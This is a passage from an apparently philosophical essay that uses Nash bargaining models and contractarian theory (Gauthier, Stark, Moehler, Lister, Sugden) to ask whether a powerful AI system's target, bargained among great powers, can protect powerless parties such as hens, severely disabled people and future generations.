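| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
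| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both powers would accept an even split of the world's future resources as long as each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. A power with a 92% chance of victory would settle for half to avoid an 8% chance of ending up with almost nothing. This requires no moral premise, because each side is insuring against its own loss of power.

The more powerful side still gets better terms. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the Nash solution gives it about 8,850 units and its rival about 1,150. This split is far from equal, though the rival gets much more than the 2.5 units it would have settled for.

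The argument depends heavily on the powers' attitude to risk. If each additional unit were worth the same to them, an even chance of getting 10,000 units or 1 would be worth 5,000.5, so neither would accept a guaranteed 5,000 instead. A government that wanted to control everything, and saw little difference between half and nothing, would be even less willing to take that deal.

It also depends on timing. Suppose the odds are even today but will be 90 to 10 next year, with either power equally likely to be ahead. Whoever pulls ahead, the gains from a deal will fall from 9,800 units to 6,016. Forethought shows that, in the model, two sides who share the same information and update on it rationally should generally expect these gains to shrink as they learn more. Both do better by dealing early, even if one is already ahead.

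The deal is hard to keep once the uncertainty has gone. In Vanderschraaf's game, the threat of punishment works because there is always likely to be another round. A decisive victory is more like a last round, and a power about to win has no reason to fear sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought discusses some ways around this. The two powers could grow in step, so that neither can ever win outright, or jointly build an impartial military force, controlled by AI systems, to enforce the deal. They could also install AI systems that enforce the terms even against the government that built them. Each power would then have to verify that the other's system worked as described, and either might develop a decisive technology in secret. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal is possible, though more hopeful than not.

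### Who can be insured?

Sugden (2022), in *Relational equality, mutual benefit and social insurance*, describes a poor island that has to decide whether to open itself to foreign trade. Trade would make most islanders richer and some poorer, and in the long run nobody can predict who will lose. As insurance against being one of the losers, a prudent islander would vote for trade only with a tax-funded scheme that guarantees everyone some share of the gains. The winners also have a lasting reason to pay for the scheme, because they want the losers to keep supporting the policy.

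The scheme covers the islanders because each might lose and each has a vote. Sugden makes a similar distinction in the modern economy, using three invented characters. Jo, a well-paid London lawyer, likes to holiday in Thailand and may have more to do with Charoen, a waiter there, than with Jamie, who works at a McDonald's in Middlesbrough. Yet Jo has a social insurance obligation to Jamie and not to Charoen, because Jo and Jamie belong to the same scheme.

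Self-interest gives the powerful even less reason to protect animals than to protect Charoen. The United States and China each want to protect the loser of a contest between them because either could lose, but their officials know they won't become hens. Hens also can't withdraw their support from a policy that treats them badly.

By the same reasoning, self-interest gives bargainers a reason to protect some severely dependent humans but not others. A bargainer might have a stroke or develop dementia, and so has a selfish reason to want good care for people with these conditions. Eriksson argues that self-interested people might agree to insure themselves against becoming severely disabled later in life, but that this gives them no reason to include people who have been severely disabled from birth. Similarly, no one alive today can turn out to be a person born two centuries from now. Someone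 who expected to live that long would want the world to remain habitable, which would help future people, but would have no selfish reason to reserve a share of it for them.

Advanced AI could make this kind of insurance attractive to many more people. Forethought notes that people may find it harder to earn back lost wealth by working, so today's ordinary workers could end up with little to offer or withhold. While they can still vote or strike, they have a reason to want guarantees and some means of getting them.

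Everyone alive would benefit from a rule that the strong must share with the weak, as insurance in case AI systems become so capable that humans are the powerless party. But Vanderschraaf's providers follow such a rule because they will soon be recipients again. AI systems that never expected to need human help would have no such reason, even if humans had followed the rule by treating hens well.

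So insurance doesn't give the two powers a reason to protect animals, but it can let them do so while giving up little of what they gain from a deal. Suppose that the powers have even odds and agree to reserve 1,000 of the 10,000 units for animals. Each then gets 4,500 units instead of 5,000, and its satisfaction falls from 3.699 to 3.653. Without any deal, its expected satisfaction would be 2. The animals' share therefore reduces each power's gain from the agreement by less than 3%. Powers that cared even slightly about animals might well accept that loss, but powers that cared only about their own resources would keep the 1,000 units.

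## Can the protections be a stage settled before bargaining begins?

Insurance gives the powerful no reason to protect hens, people born with severe disabilities or anyone who will live two centuries from now. A designer who wants to protect them anyway can take their protection out of the bargain. At a *prior stage*, before anyone negotiates, somebody decides who counts and what nobody may bargain away. A and B then bargain over whatever is left.

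Many ordinary negotiations work like this. Two firms discussing a merger argue about the price, but neither suggests including the warehouse next door, which belongs to someone else. Property law ruled that out before they met, and nobody thinks this makes their negotiation pointless.

In the example, a floor of 20 units for C left A with 50 and B with 30, each ten more than they would have after a fight. Mutual advantage still explains why A and B accept those terms. It doesn't explain C's 20 units, but this view doesn't require it to.

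The reply also casts doubt on step 2 of the objection, that A and B lose something by protecting C. They lose ten units each only by comparison with the exclusion deal. If 20 of the units were never theirs, they have lost nothing, just as a thief loses nothing of his own by returning a stolen wallet. So the dispute depends on what A and B may treat as their own when they start to bargain.

### Gauthier's ban on profiting from harm

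Gauthier used a rule he called the Lockean proviso to limit what people may bring to the bargain. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, had allowed people to take unowned things as long as they left enough for others. Gauthier's version forbids people to better their own position through interaction that makes someone else worse off, compared with what each would have had if they had never met.

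Suppose A and B would each have 30 units on their own. In a fight, A ends up with 40 and B with 20, so A is ten units better off than alone and B is ten worse off. The proviso cancels this transfer by moving the disagreement point from 40 and 20 to 30 and 30. That still leaves 40 units to gain, and the Nash solution becomes 50 and 50 instead of 60 and 40.

The proviso permits a good deal of harm. A may walk past while B drowns, since B would have drowned if A had never existed. If A would have eaten all the fruit on an island when alone there, A may still eat it all after B washes ashore, even though B will starve, because A is no better off for B's presence.

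Since Gauthier couldn't rely on a moral premise, he defended the proviso by arguing that people won't reliably keep a deal with someone who has robbed them. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post about his book, quotes his summary: if you seize the products of my labour and then propose a deal, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

He illustrates this with a society of masters and slaves. The masters spend a lot on coercion and the slaves suffer from it, so both would gain if the masters put away their whips and the slaves agreed to go on serving. But once the whips are gone, the former slaves have no reason to serve. The masters can have a stable agreement only if they give up what they gained by force.

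Gauthier's argument works if enforcing an unequal deal would use up more than A gains from it. Suppose B will break the 60–40 deal whenever A isn't watching, but will keep a 50–50 deal unwatched. If watching B takes 12 of A's 60 units, A ends up with 48 and would do better with the equal split. If it takes only five, A keeps 55 and has no selfish reason to accept the proviso. A shared AI system might enforce the deal with very few resources by carrying out the terms itself. A would then no longer need B's voluntary compliance, and the argument would lose most of its force.

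B's refusal may not be believable either. B would get 40 units from the unfair deal and only 20 from a fight, so by refusing, B would give up 20 units to protest the loss of 10. B might benefit from a reputation for refusing, since it would discourage people from robbing B. But A could build a reputation for refusing anything less than 60, and Gauthier needs to explain why rational people would yield to B's stubbornness and not to A's.

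### Did Gauthier assume natural rights?

Vanderschraaf thinks Gauthier's starting point already contains much of the morality the agreement was meant to produce. In a passage Eriksson quotes, Vanderschraaf argues that people who follow an agreement only for mutual advantage have no reason to start from a baseline where property rights already restrict them. Secure property is one of the main things they gain by agreeing. In the example, A could keep 40 units in a fight but has to start from 30, so A gives up ten units before B offers anything in return. Vanderschraaf concludes that Gauthier has in effect assumed natural rights of the kind Locke believed in, and that his theory is "no longer a purely justice as mutual advantage theory".

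Some contractarians would also move the baseline. Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, accepts the usual view that it would be irrational to comply with a distribution that makes one worse off, but he measures "worse off" against what would happen if the parties failed to agree, whereas Gauthier measures it against never having met. In the example, failing to agree would leave A with 40 and B with 20.

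Gauthier has a reasonable answer to Vanderschraaf. A natural right holds whether or not other people find it useful to respect it, but Gauthier's proviso binds people only insofar as they expect to gain from cooperating with each other. A rule that depends on expected gains is at least the right kind of rule for a theory of mutual advantage, even if the argument from compliance doesn't quite establish the proviso.

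But this answer leaves C unprotected. A and B expect no gain from cooperating with C, so the proviso doesn't restrict what they do to C. If Gauthier extended the proviso to C regardless, Vanderschraaf's charge would be correct. The proviso is a precedent for settling something before the bargain begins, but it protects the weaker bargainer and not the powerless.

Even a moral version of the proviso that covered everybody would protect the powerless badly, because it measures gains and losses against what each party would have had without the other. A farmer who clears a forest doesn't gain through interaction with the deer there, since he would have cleared it without them. He does gain from his hens, but a hen bred for a farm wouldn't exist without farmers, so it's hard to say what she would have had in their absence. A severely dependent person would soon die if nobody else existed, so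 neglect leaves her no worse off by this measure. People born two centuries from now wouldn't exist without the present generation. Designers who want to protect any of these groups need a baseline that describes a decent life.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as a bargain between people who each want as much as possible. His rational cooperators instead try to make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. In the example, this gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which also measures each party's gain against the most it could have gained. A and B get 60 and 40 if they are the only parties, and C gets 13.3 if it is a party too. Somebody still has to decide whether C is a party before the new rule can be applied.

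### Separate claims for dependants

On Stark's reading, Rawls offers a different precedent. He holds that people have claims of justice because they have two moral powers, the capacities for a sense of justice and for forming a conception of the good. But he also follows Hume in connecting justice with cooperation between people of roughly equal ability. These ideas seem to conflict, because someone too disabled to take part in the economy can have both moral powers and still have nothing to exchange.

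In Stark's solution, personhood gives everyone a claim, whether or not they can cooperate. Reciprocity, the principle that people who contribute to a joint product should get a fair return, applies only among those who can contribute.

She distinguishes two notions of mutual advantage that correspond to this division. On the *strict* notion, everyone who contributes benefits and nobody else does. On the *relaxed* notion, everyone who contributes must benefit, but others may too. The exclusion deal is mutually advantageous in the strict sense. Compared with a fight, the 50, 30 and 20 split is mutually advantageous only in the relaxed sense. That sense allows C's 20 units, and personhood is supposed to explain why C should get them.

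Stark thinks the two relationships carry different dangers. Contributors may exploit one another, while people who can't contribute are more likely to suffer neglect and a loss of standing. So she thinks a single set of principles might be acceptable to neither group, because principles built around reciprocity would suit dependants badly and principles without it would let contributors exploit each other.

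This lets the designer answer step 5 of the objection, that a moral claim strong enough to protect C also determines how to treat A and B. If C's claim rests on need, and the claims of A and B rest on what they contribute, the designer can accept C's claim without settling theirs.

Stark's separation is not a complete model for a bargained target, though. Rawls doesn't let A and B bargain over their part, because he thinks threats are irrelevant to justice. And a hen doesn't have the two moral powers. A designer could keep the separation and base C's claim on the capacity to suffer instead, but that adds a moral premise that A may find harder to accept than a duty to disabled people.

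### Stark's constitutional convention

Rawls's theory works in stages. People behind the veil of ignorance choose principles of justice, delegates then write a constitution that applies them, and legislators later make laws within it. At the first stage, Rawls assumes that every citizen can cooperate fully over a complete life. He presents this mainly as a way to postpone difficult questions about healthcare. Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, points out that the assumption also postpones the larger question of what income or wealth, if any, people who can't cooperate should get.

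She wants to keep the assumption in the first stage, where the parties choose the *difference principle*, which allows inequalities of wealth only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. If that group included people who can't contribute, the principle would ignore both contribution and special needs. The economist Kenneth Arrow had also warned that the principle might require society to spend almost everything on medical procedures that barely keep someone alive.

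Stark therefore drops the assumption at the second stage. The delegates who write the constitution have to imagine that they might be too disabled to cooperate. They would then want the constitution to guarantee the highest possible social minimum, covering food, shelter, clothing, transport and similar needs. The delegates act as trustees for the people they represent who lack the two moral powers, but as trustees they don't know whom they represent and don't bargain.

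In this scheme, dependants' claims come after the terms for contributors. Stark says that the guarantee must stay within limits set by the difference principle, which at this point applies only to contributors. If C's guarantee were settled first, it would instead limit what A and B could agree to.

The order makes a large difference in the 100-unit example. Rawls wouldn't start from the parties' strength in a fight, and with a fixed stock, the difference principle would give A and B 50 units each. Any unit given to C would then have to come from A or B, leaving the worst-off contributor with less than 50. Taken strictly, the limit leaves C with nothing. Stark seems to mean a looser limit, which rules out taxes so high that they damage the economy and hurt the worst-off contributors. On that reading C could get a share, but the contributors' prospects would still set the maximum.

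### Nussbaum's objection to waiting

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects to postponing consideration of dependants. *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice* reports that she reads Rawls as leaving all consideration of people with cognitive disabilities to the legislative stage. If she is right, nobody can consider them when choosing the basic principles. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum traces the problem to confusing the question of who designs a society's principles with the question of whom the principles are for. The social contract tradition assumes that these are the same people, but someone who cannot help design the principles could still be one of the people they are for.

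The philosopher Eva Kittay makes a similar complaint, which Stark quotes. Kittay thinks an egalitarian theory that hopes to include everyone must address dependency from the beginning, and she would drop the assumption of full cooperation entirely.

Stark partly agrees about the postponement. Rawls compares his method to starting from an easy case and extending the result to harder ones. Stark replies that this doesn't work for principles that need the agreement of everyone they govern, because we can't use what people able to work would choose to infer what people unable to work would accept. In her later paper, she therefore suggests treating the two questions separately, rather than making the one about dependants secondary.

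Her 2007 paper gives a practical reason for the original order. People who can't cooperate depend on what others produce, so delegates need to know how much there will be before promising anyone a share. She adds that the early decisions are provisional. If the difference principle left too little for adequate care, it might have to be reconsidered, and perhaps even the idea of reciprocity behind it.

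That concession answers Nussbaum fairly well, but it also changes which principle ultimately decides the terms. If inadequate care for C is a reason to revise the terms between A and B, then a standard of adequate care was limiting those terms all along. *An Incomplete Inclusion of Non-Cooperators into a Rawlsian Theory of Justice* counts Stark's proposal among the few that respect Rawls's reasons for the assumption, though, as its title suggests, it describes her inclusion of the people he left out as incomplete.

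Her practical point matters less for the designers of an AI system, because they can reserve a proportion instead of a fixed number of units. They could promise C a fifth of the eventual total, or ban certain kinds of harm, without first knowing how much A and B will have to divide.

### No bargain without earlier decisions

The designer could argue more boldly that every bargain, including the exclusion deal, already has a prior stage. Nash's formula can't produce a result until somebody has decided who the parties are, what they may divide, what happens if they don't agree, and how to measure their satisfaction. Changing any of these decisions can change the result.

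| Decision changed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: A and B divide 100 units, and a fight would leave them 40 and 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Parties: C has a trustee who starts from zero | 53.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| What they may divide: 20 of the units already belong to C | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| No agreement: A and B each keep the 30 they would have had alone | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Measurement: B's satisfaction is the square root of its units | 61.5 | 38.5 | 0 |

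In the last case, B is cautious. Its first few units of gain matter more to it than later ones, so it settles for slightly less. Designers could find this out by asking which gambles B would accept, but they might also think that a party shouldn't get less because it is nervous. Measurement is much harder for C. A hen's choices between two cages and her stress hormones are both evidence of what she wants, but they may conflict.

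If someone has to decide who counts and what belongs to them in any case, the critic can't object merely because the designers made one of these decisions before bargaining began. Counting only A and B is also a decision, and so is treating all 100 units as theirs.

Seth Baum makes a closely related argument in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020), which responds to the many proposals to have an AI system follow society's combined ethical views. Baum argues that society has no single combined view, because the result depends on three choices: whose views count (*standing*), how to identify those views (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). Designers have to make these choices at the start rather than leave them to the AI system, because the system would need some answer before it could work out what society wants.

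Baum was writing about combining views, not about bargaining between parties with unequal power. But standing corresponds to the choice of parties, measurement to the scale for their satisfaction, and aggregation to the choice of Nash's rule over, say, adding up everyone's welfare. A bargained target also requires deciding what the parties may divide and what happens if they fail to agree. Baum also notes that similar questions, such as whether to count future generations or the AI system itself, arise for ethical theories that aren't based on society's views. So a critic who replaced the bargain with a moral theory would still have to decide about C.

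Some of these decisions can look purely technical and still involve taking a position on floors. Vanderschraaf, for example, narrows down the possible agreements by requiring that people not have to renegotiate when the gains from cooperation grow or shrink. Eriksson notes that this requirement conflicts with theories of justice that rely on a threshold, such as a minimum level of welfare. A floor of 20 units gives C half of the gains when peace saves 40 units but only a third when it saves 60.

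### Voting on who may vote

Political theorists call the question of standing the *boundary problem*, which Frederick Whelan described in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem* (1983). A democracy settles disputes by voting, but it can't use a vote to settle who belongs to the electorate, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. A second vote to decide that would raise the same problem.

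One popular solution is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects. Robert Goodin found this circular in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who votes. For example, a town's vote affects villages downstream if the town decides to build a dam, but may not if it decides against one. Goodin proposes including everyone who might be affected by any option that could come up. He accepts that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

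A bargain over a powerful AI system has the same problem on a larger scale, since such a system could affect almost anyone. On Goodin's principle, people born two centuries from now have as good a claim to representation as people alive now. Hens do too if their interests count, which the principle doesn't settle. But if everyone affected is represented, those with no power will receive nearly all the gains from peace, as the flock of 98 hens did.

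### Letting power decide

A strict contractarian can accept that every bargain needs a prior stage but deny that this stage has to be a moral one. On this view, each of the four decisions has a factual answer. The parties are whoever can help or hinder the others. They may divide whatever they could actually get. If they don't agree, each gets whatever it would actually have without an agreement, as Viminitz holds. Their satisfaction is whatever moves them to accept or refuse an offer. C is absent because it can't affect what A and B do, so nobody has to judge that C doesn't matter.

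This is a strong reply, and it answers most of the boundary problem. Someone has to decide who gets a vote, but anyone with an army is a party to the bargain even if nobody chose to include them.

But the facts of power change over time, so designers still have to choose when to measure them. Suppose A could spend the next year building weapons, after which it would keep 50 units in a fight and B only ten. The Nash solution would then give A 70 units instead of 60. If the designers announce that they will measure everyone's strength at the end of the year, A has a reason to spend up to ten units on weapons. B has the same reason to arm against A. If each spends eight units and their efforts cancel out, they end up with 52 and 32 instead of 60 and 40. Both would do better to agree now that later increases in strength won't count.

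According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost every contract theory has a similar rule, which bans force and fraud in making the agreement. The encyclopedia gives a prudential reason for the ban. If one party may use violence to get a signature, the other has no security and is no better off than before. But it sees a fine line between threatening people with violence and letting the threat of poverty persuade them to sign. It also says that any rules for reaching an agreement must come from outside the agreement, from a source that could be natural, rational or conventional.

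Self-interest can therefore justify some of what happens at the prior stage. A and B have good selfish reasons to ban an arms race between themselves, and perhaps to ban fraud, but not to reserve anything for C, who can't join an arms race. Where the facts of power leave something unsettled, the designers' choices will change how A and B divide the gains, but C will still get nothing.

So the argument that every bargain needs a prior stage shows that excluding C results from particular decisions and isn't simply what bargaining requires. But it proves less than the designer hoped, because it doesn't show that A and B have any reason to decide differently.

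### Who settles the prior stage?

Suppose A and B meet before the main negotiation to decide whether to reserve 20 units for C. If they care only about their own units, they both refuse, because they can make the exclusion deal instead. The preliminary meeting is therefore another bargain between the same parties, with the same result.

Before that meeting, too, somebody has to decide who attends and what happens if A and B disagree about the rules. They could hold a still earlier meeting to decide that, but an infinite series of meetings would never produce an AI system. In practice, the series stops with whoever is strong enough to insist on attending, which excludes C.

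A veil of ignorance would change the result, but A and B know who they are, so someone would have to persuade them to reason as if they didn't.

Suppose somebody else, such as the company that builds the system, settles the prior stage. The company reserves 20 units for C and invites A and B to bargain over the other 80. A asks why it should accept this arrangement.

The company could answer that it will refuse to build the system without the protections. If A and B can't build one without the company and would have to fight if they had no system, they will accept. But the company is then a third powerful party using some of its bargaining strength on C's behalf. It may do so because its customers dislike cruelty to animals, in which case C's protection will last as long as the customers keep caring and can take their business elsewhere. Or it may think C's suffering matters in itself, which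 is a moral reason.

It could instead say that a legislature approved the reserved share. That may be a good reason for A to obey, but it raises Whelan's problem again, because someone decided who could vote for the legislature and left out hens and future people. If the voters protected C because it benefited them, C's protection depends on their interests. If they protected C for its own sake, the vote's authority explains why A should comply, but the voters' own reason was moral.

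The company's remaining option is to tell A that C has a claim to those units no matter who is strong enough to take them. This claim doesn't need an earlier bargain to establish it, so the regress stops. Even if A doesn't believe it, A could still sign as long as A and B can't get rid of the company and make the exclusion deal, because 50 units are better than 40.

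## Can a mixture of bargaining and moral protection be defended as a mixture?

A designer can admit that C's protection rests on a moral claim. A *hybrid design* is a target that openly combines a bargain among the powerful with protections justified on other grounds. Its defender accepts the objection through step 4, which says that the protection needs a moral reason, but rejects step 6, which says that this reason makes the bargain redundant.

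### Changing the power and changing the floor

We can check whether the bargain affects the result by changing a party's strength. With a floor of 20 for C, the result was 50 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C. Suppose A's army is weaker than everyone thought, so that a fight would leave A with 30 units instead of 40, and B still with 20. A and B can still share 80 units, which is now 30 more than their combined fallbacks. Each gains 15, so the result is 45 for A, 35 for B and 20 for C.

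| Floor for C | A's fallback | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 30 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| 30 | 40 | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The floor alone determines what C gets. The gap between A and B depends only on their fallbacks. Whatever the floor, the gap is 20 units when A's fallback is 40 and ten when it is 30. The designers can therefore use the bargain to decide whether A should have 50 units or 45, which they can't decide from a rule that nobody should have fewer than 20.

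The critic may answer that something can affect a result without justifying it, as a bribe affects a corrupt judge's verdict. So the table shows that the bargain makes a difference, but the defender still has to explain why A's army should be allowed to affect the result.

### Moehler's two contracts

*The scope of instrumental morality* (Moehler, 2013) combines morality and bargaining in a general theory of the social contract. Where members of a society share moral rules, those rules govern them. Moehler calls these rules *traditional morality* and treats people's acceptance of them as a first contract. The rules can include duties to animals or to people who need constant care, if the members believe in such duties.

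A second contract covers what Moehler calls cases of conflict. In these, the parties have appealed to their moral ideals, to custom and to an independent arbitrator without settling their dispute. They care too much about it to live with it unresolved, and may turn to destruction instead. They no longer have any relevant moral ground in common, but they still share an interest in lasting peace.

Moehler derives a rule for these cases from self-interest. Each party may pursue its own interests as long as its opponents start from at least a minimum standard of living, if the disputed goods allow it, and can gain more "according to their relative bargaining power". The imaginary people who choose this rule know how the world works, but not which conflicts they will face or whether they will be the stronger side. They want to stay alive, and they value long-term peace more than holding out in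 any one dispute. Moehler leaves out any concern they might have for their opponents, because such concern would already have helped to settle the dispute.

This resembles the design that gives 50, 30 and 20, with a minimum for everyone and power deciding the rest, except that the minimum here covers only "opponents", and C is nobody's opponent. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, explain that equality enters the theory because even the weakest party to a conflict can kill the strongest. That is true of a poor man with a knife, but not of a hen or someone who will be born in two centuries.

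C's protection therefore has to come from traditional morality, and it lasts only as long as people agree about it. Suppose A thinks that hens matter and B thinks they are machines. If this dispute becomes serious enough to fight over and nobody can settle it, A and B will bargain over the hens. The hens may still get something, because A's concern for them is one of A's interests, but A will have to give something up in return. A hybrid design needs a protection that holds even when the bargainers disagree about C, but Moehler's moral level stops protecting C in that situation.

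### Does self-interest support even Moehler's minimum?

Messina and Wiens doubt that self-interest can justify the minimum for weak bargainers either. They read the minimum as a raised starting point, not as a floor under the result. The difference can be seen in a case without C. If a fight would leave A with 50 units and B with ten, the Nash solution gives A 70 and B 30.

If a decent life takes 25 units, a floor of 25 changes nothing, because B already gets 30. On Messina and Wiens's reading, B first receives the 15 units it lacks, and then bargains over the other 85 as though a fight would leave it with 25. A ends up with 55 and B with 45. B would have had enough for a decent life anyway, so A has no selfish reason to give up the 15 units.

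If a decent life takes 35 units, the Nash solution leaves B short, and B might threaten to fight. B would now receive 25 units first, which leaves 75. That isn't enough to give A the 50 it could keep by fighting and B another 35, so A would rather fight. Messina and Wiens prove that, in their model, this happens whenever the Nash solution leaves the weaker party below the minimum.

That proof depends on their reading, which helps B twice, by giving it units and by improving its fallback. A plain floor of 35 would leave A with 65, much better than a fight. Still, B's threat is hard to believe, since B would give up 30 units to get 10.

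Messina and Wiens conclude that the minimum needs support from outside ordinary self-interest, perhaps from a thin conception of fairness. This is awkward for Moehler, who wanted to do without such a conception, but not for the defender of a hybrid design, who already accepts that ordinary self-interest is not enough to support the minimum.

### Levels in between

Van Schoelandt (2019), in *Between Traditional and Minimal Moralities*, assumes Moehler's theory but thinks its two levels, traditional and minimal morality, are a simplification. Minimal morality supports only very limited cooperation, so people have good reason not to fall back on it when they share at least some values. Van Schoelandt argues for a continuum of levels between the two, with several operating in one society at the same time.

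Suppose A and B agree that torturing animals for fun is wrong, partly agree about cages, and disagree completely about eating meat. Designers could ban the torture outright. For cages, they could apply whatever limited principle A and B share, perhaps that nobody should make an animal suffer without a serious reason. A and B could then bargain over the rest. This is more realistic than drawing a single boundary between morality and power, but C's protection still depends on how much A and B happen to agree.

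### Humanity beside justice

Hume combines bargaining and moral protection without making moral duties depend on an agreement. Duties of humanity have a different source from the rules of justice but, as Sugden argues, they need not be weaker.

On Sugden's reading, Hume explains the rules of justice in two stages. People first respect one another's possessions out of self-interest, because they are all better off if everyone does so. As a society grows, its members are more tempted to cheat, and self-interest is no longer enough to make them follow the rules. But bystanders sympathise with the victims of cheating and disapprove of the cheats, so people come to see the rules, which began as something like a bargain, as moral obligations.

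The virtue of humanity needs only one stage, in which people feel for someone in misery and disapprove of anyone who callously walks past. A single act of helping does obvious good, whereas paying a debt may do no visible good except as part of a general practice of paying debts.

So a duty to relieve C need not settle how A and B divide the other 80 units, just as a duty to feed a starving stranger doesn't settle how much rent a tenant owes.

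Sugden's sick-pay scheme is a mixture of this kind if humanity leads the workmates to include those who can't contribute. Vanderschraaf wants to show that the inclusive rule is a rule of justice. Sugden isn't sure why that would matter, and asks, "What more need one ask?"

A designer still needs to decide how many units C should get. Hume thought the rich should give from their "superfluities". That suggests taking C's units from what A and B can spare, but it leaves open how many.

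### Which duties depend on being returned?

Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, offers a principled way to decide which duties can depend on an agreement. Rawls assumed that people will comply with just rules only if they expect others to comply. Lister argues that this condition applies to duties of fair sharing, but not to duties of aid or duties not to kill or torture.

If you can easily and safely save a drowning man, you have a duty to do it, even if he wouldn't have saved you. This duty depends on the danger he is in, not on how his life compares with yours. Fair sharing does depend on that comparison, and it can matter even when both parties are already comfortable. In Lister's view, its point is to establish a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals, which one side can't do alone.

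This gives the designer a reason of the kind needed to answer the objection, one that supports protecting C but doesn't extend to the division between A and B. Once C is no longer in misery, A and B have done what a duty of aid requires, and whether A should have more than B is a different kind of question.

Lister wouldn't limit all powerless people to a minimum, though. He distinguishes people who won't reciprocate from people who can't. A severely disabled person who produces nothing shows no disrespect to anyone, so she keeps her claim to a fair share and doesn't have to rely on aid. A hen can't take part in mutual recognition, so on this account it would presumably have only the more limited claim.

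A also can't use Lister's theory to justify profiting from its army forever. He thinks it is unjust to exploit good luck to claim a larger share of what people produce together. Two nations with no authority above them may be excused from sharing fairly, because neither can be sure that the other would do the same. But a shared AI system that enforced their agreement could provide that assurance, and on Lister's view the nations would then have no excuse for keeping the bargain's unfair terms.

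### Why only up to a floor?

The critic asks why C's suffering, if it counts, stops counting at 20 units. One answer, based on Lister's distinction, is that the duty is to relieve C, not to make C equal. The floor should then be set at whatever C needs, which is partly a factual matter.

The defender can also argue that animals should count, but not equally with humans. Cohen (2008) argues in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts* that contractors can agree to norms that give some animals moral standing but still discount animals' welfare when it conflicts with human welfare. Many people probably hold a view like this. But Cohen expects the discount because the contractors are likely to be partial to humans, and an impartial critic objects to that partiality. A similar discount would also be hard to justify for people who are severely disabled or not yet born.

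Another answer appeals to moral disagreement. Most people think torturing animals is wrong, but they disagree about what else animals are owed, so designers should build in the protections people agree on and leave the rest to negotiation. Suppose A thinks C is owed at least 20 units and B thinks C is owed at least 35. They agree that C is owed at least 20. If B instead thinks C is owed nothing, a floor based on agreement would be zero.

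Designers who keep the floor at 20 anyway are relying on their own judgment that B is wrong. They could say that they are much more certain that severe suffering is bad than that everyone should have equal shares, and that they will overrule B only when they are that certain. This is reasonable, and I think it is the best answer to the charge of arbitrariness. The exact number will still be rough, but people don't abandon a speed limit because a slightly different one would have worked as well. It would be worse if the designers had chosen 20 because A objected to anything higher.

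### Why should A's army earn anything?

Moral disagreement does not justify giving A 20 units more than B. An equal split of the remaining 80 would also avoid taking sides between their moral views, and it wouldn't reward A for being dangerous.

The defender can reply that an equal split would give A 40 units, which is no more than A could get by fighting, so A would have no reason to sign. On this view the designers have to take account of A's strength, even though it doesn't entitle A to anything.

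However, this reply doesn't justify giving A as much as the Nash solution does. The Nash solution gives A 50 units, but 41 would be enough to make A better off than in a fight, and would leave B with 39. If A's power is morally irrelevant and the designers only want to prevent a fight, they should offer A 41.

Messina and Wiens's analysis weakens the defender's possible reply that A would hold out for more. They consider parties who can't negotiate and will fight unless they both settle on the same division. If each expects the other to insist on a certain division, and both would get more from it than from a fight, neither can do better by demanding something else. That is true of 41 and 39, but also of 50 and 30 or 59 and 21. A's strength may draw attention to one of these divisions, but it doesn't make the others irrational.

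Or the defender could say that A and B should each start from what they could get in a fight and split the gains equally, because that is fair. Some people may find this acceptable. Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, connect bargaining power to what each party has at stake and what alternatives it has if talks fail. But the fact that people's moral judgments are sensitive to bargaining power doesn't show that those judgments are right. Another job offer also seems a more respectable alternative than an army.

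A more modest defence is that the floor answers the complaint about C, and A and B divide the rest on terms both can accept. This defence treats the complaint about C as separate from any complaint about bargaining power. Van Schoelandt draws a similar distinction in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, treating complaints about the effects of bargaining power as related to complaints about the vulnerable, but separate from them. The terms between A and B may not be just, and a designer who also wants justice between them needs a different design.

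### Dropping the floor together

The other main objection is that the mixture won't last. A and B would each gain ten units by dropping the floor, from 50 to 60 for A and from 30 to 40 for B.

A and B would have to do it together, because if A demands 60 while B insists on the original terms, they fight and A gets 40. Each also has a selfish reason to stop the other from cheating alone. If B secretly took ten of C's units, for example, B could spend them on weapons.

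Concern for C might stop A and B from agreeing to drop the floor. Dropping it takes 20 units from C and gives A ten of them, so A would refuse if it cared about each of C's units more than half as much as one of its own. If the change needs both signatures, A's refusal would block it. But B could offer A nearly all of the 20 units, and A would then refuse only if it cared about C's units about as much as its own.

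According to Moehler, purely rational agents as economists usually describe them decide case by case and can't commit today to what they will do if circumstances change. He therefore accepts that traditional morality probably needs some people whom the philosopher Gerald Gaus calls "rule-following punishers". They value rules partly for their own sake and will punish offenders even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. If A and B are countries with many such citizens who care about the floor, their governments may find the floor hard to drop, but C has nothing else to rely on if those citizens stop caring.

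### Could an AI system hold them to the terms?

An AI system with a fixed target might be more reliable, since it would keep giving C 20 units after A and B had changed their minds. Forethought considered using AI systems to hold two great powers to a deal that one of them might later regret. Here, the system would have to enforce a term that both want to remove.

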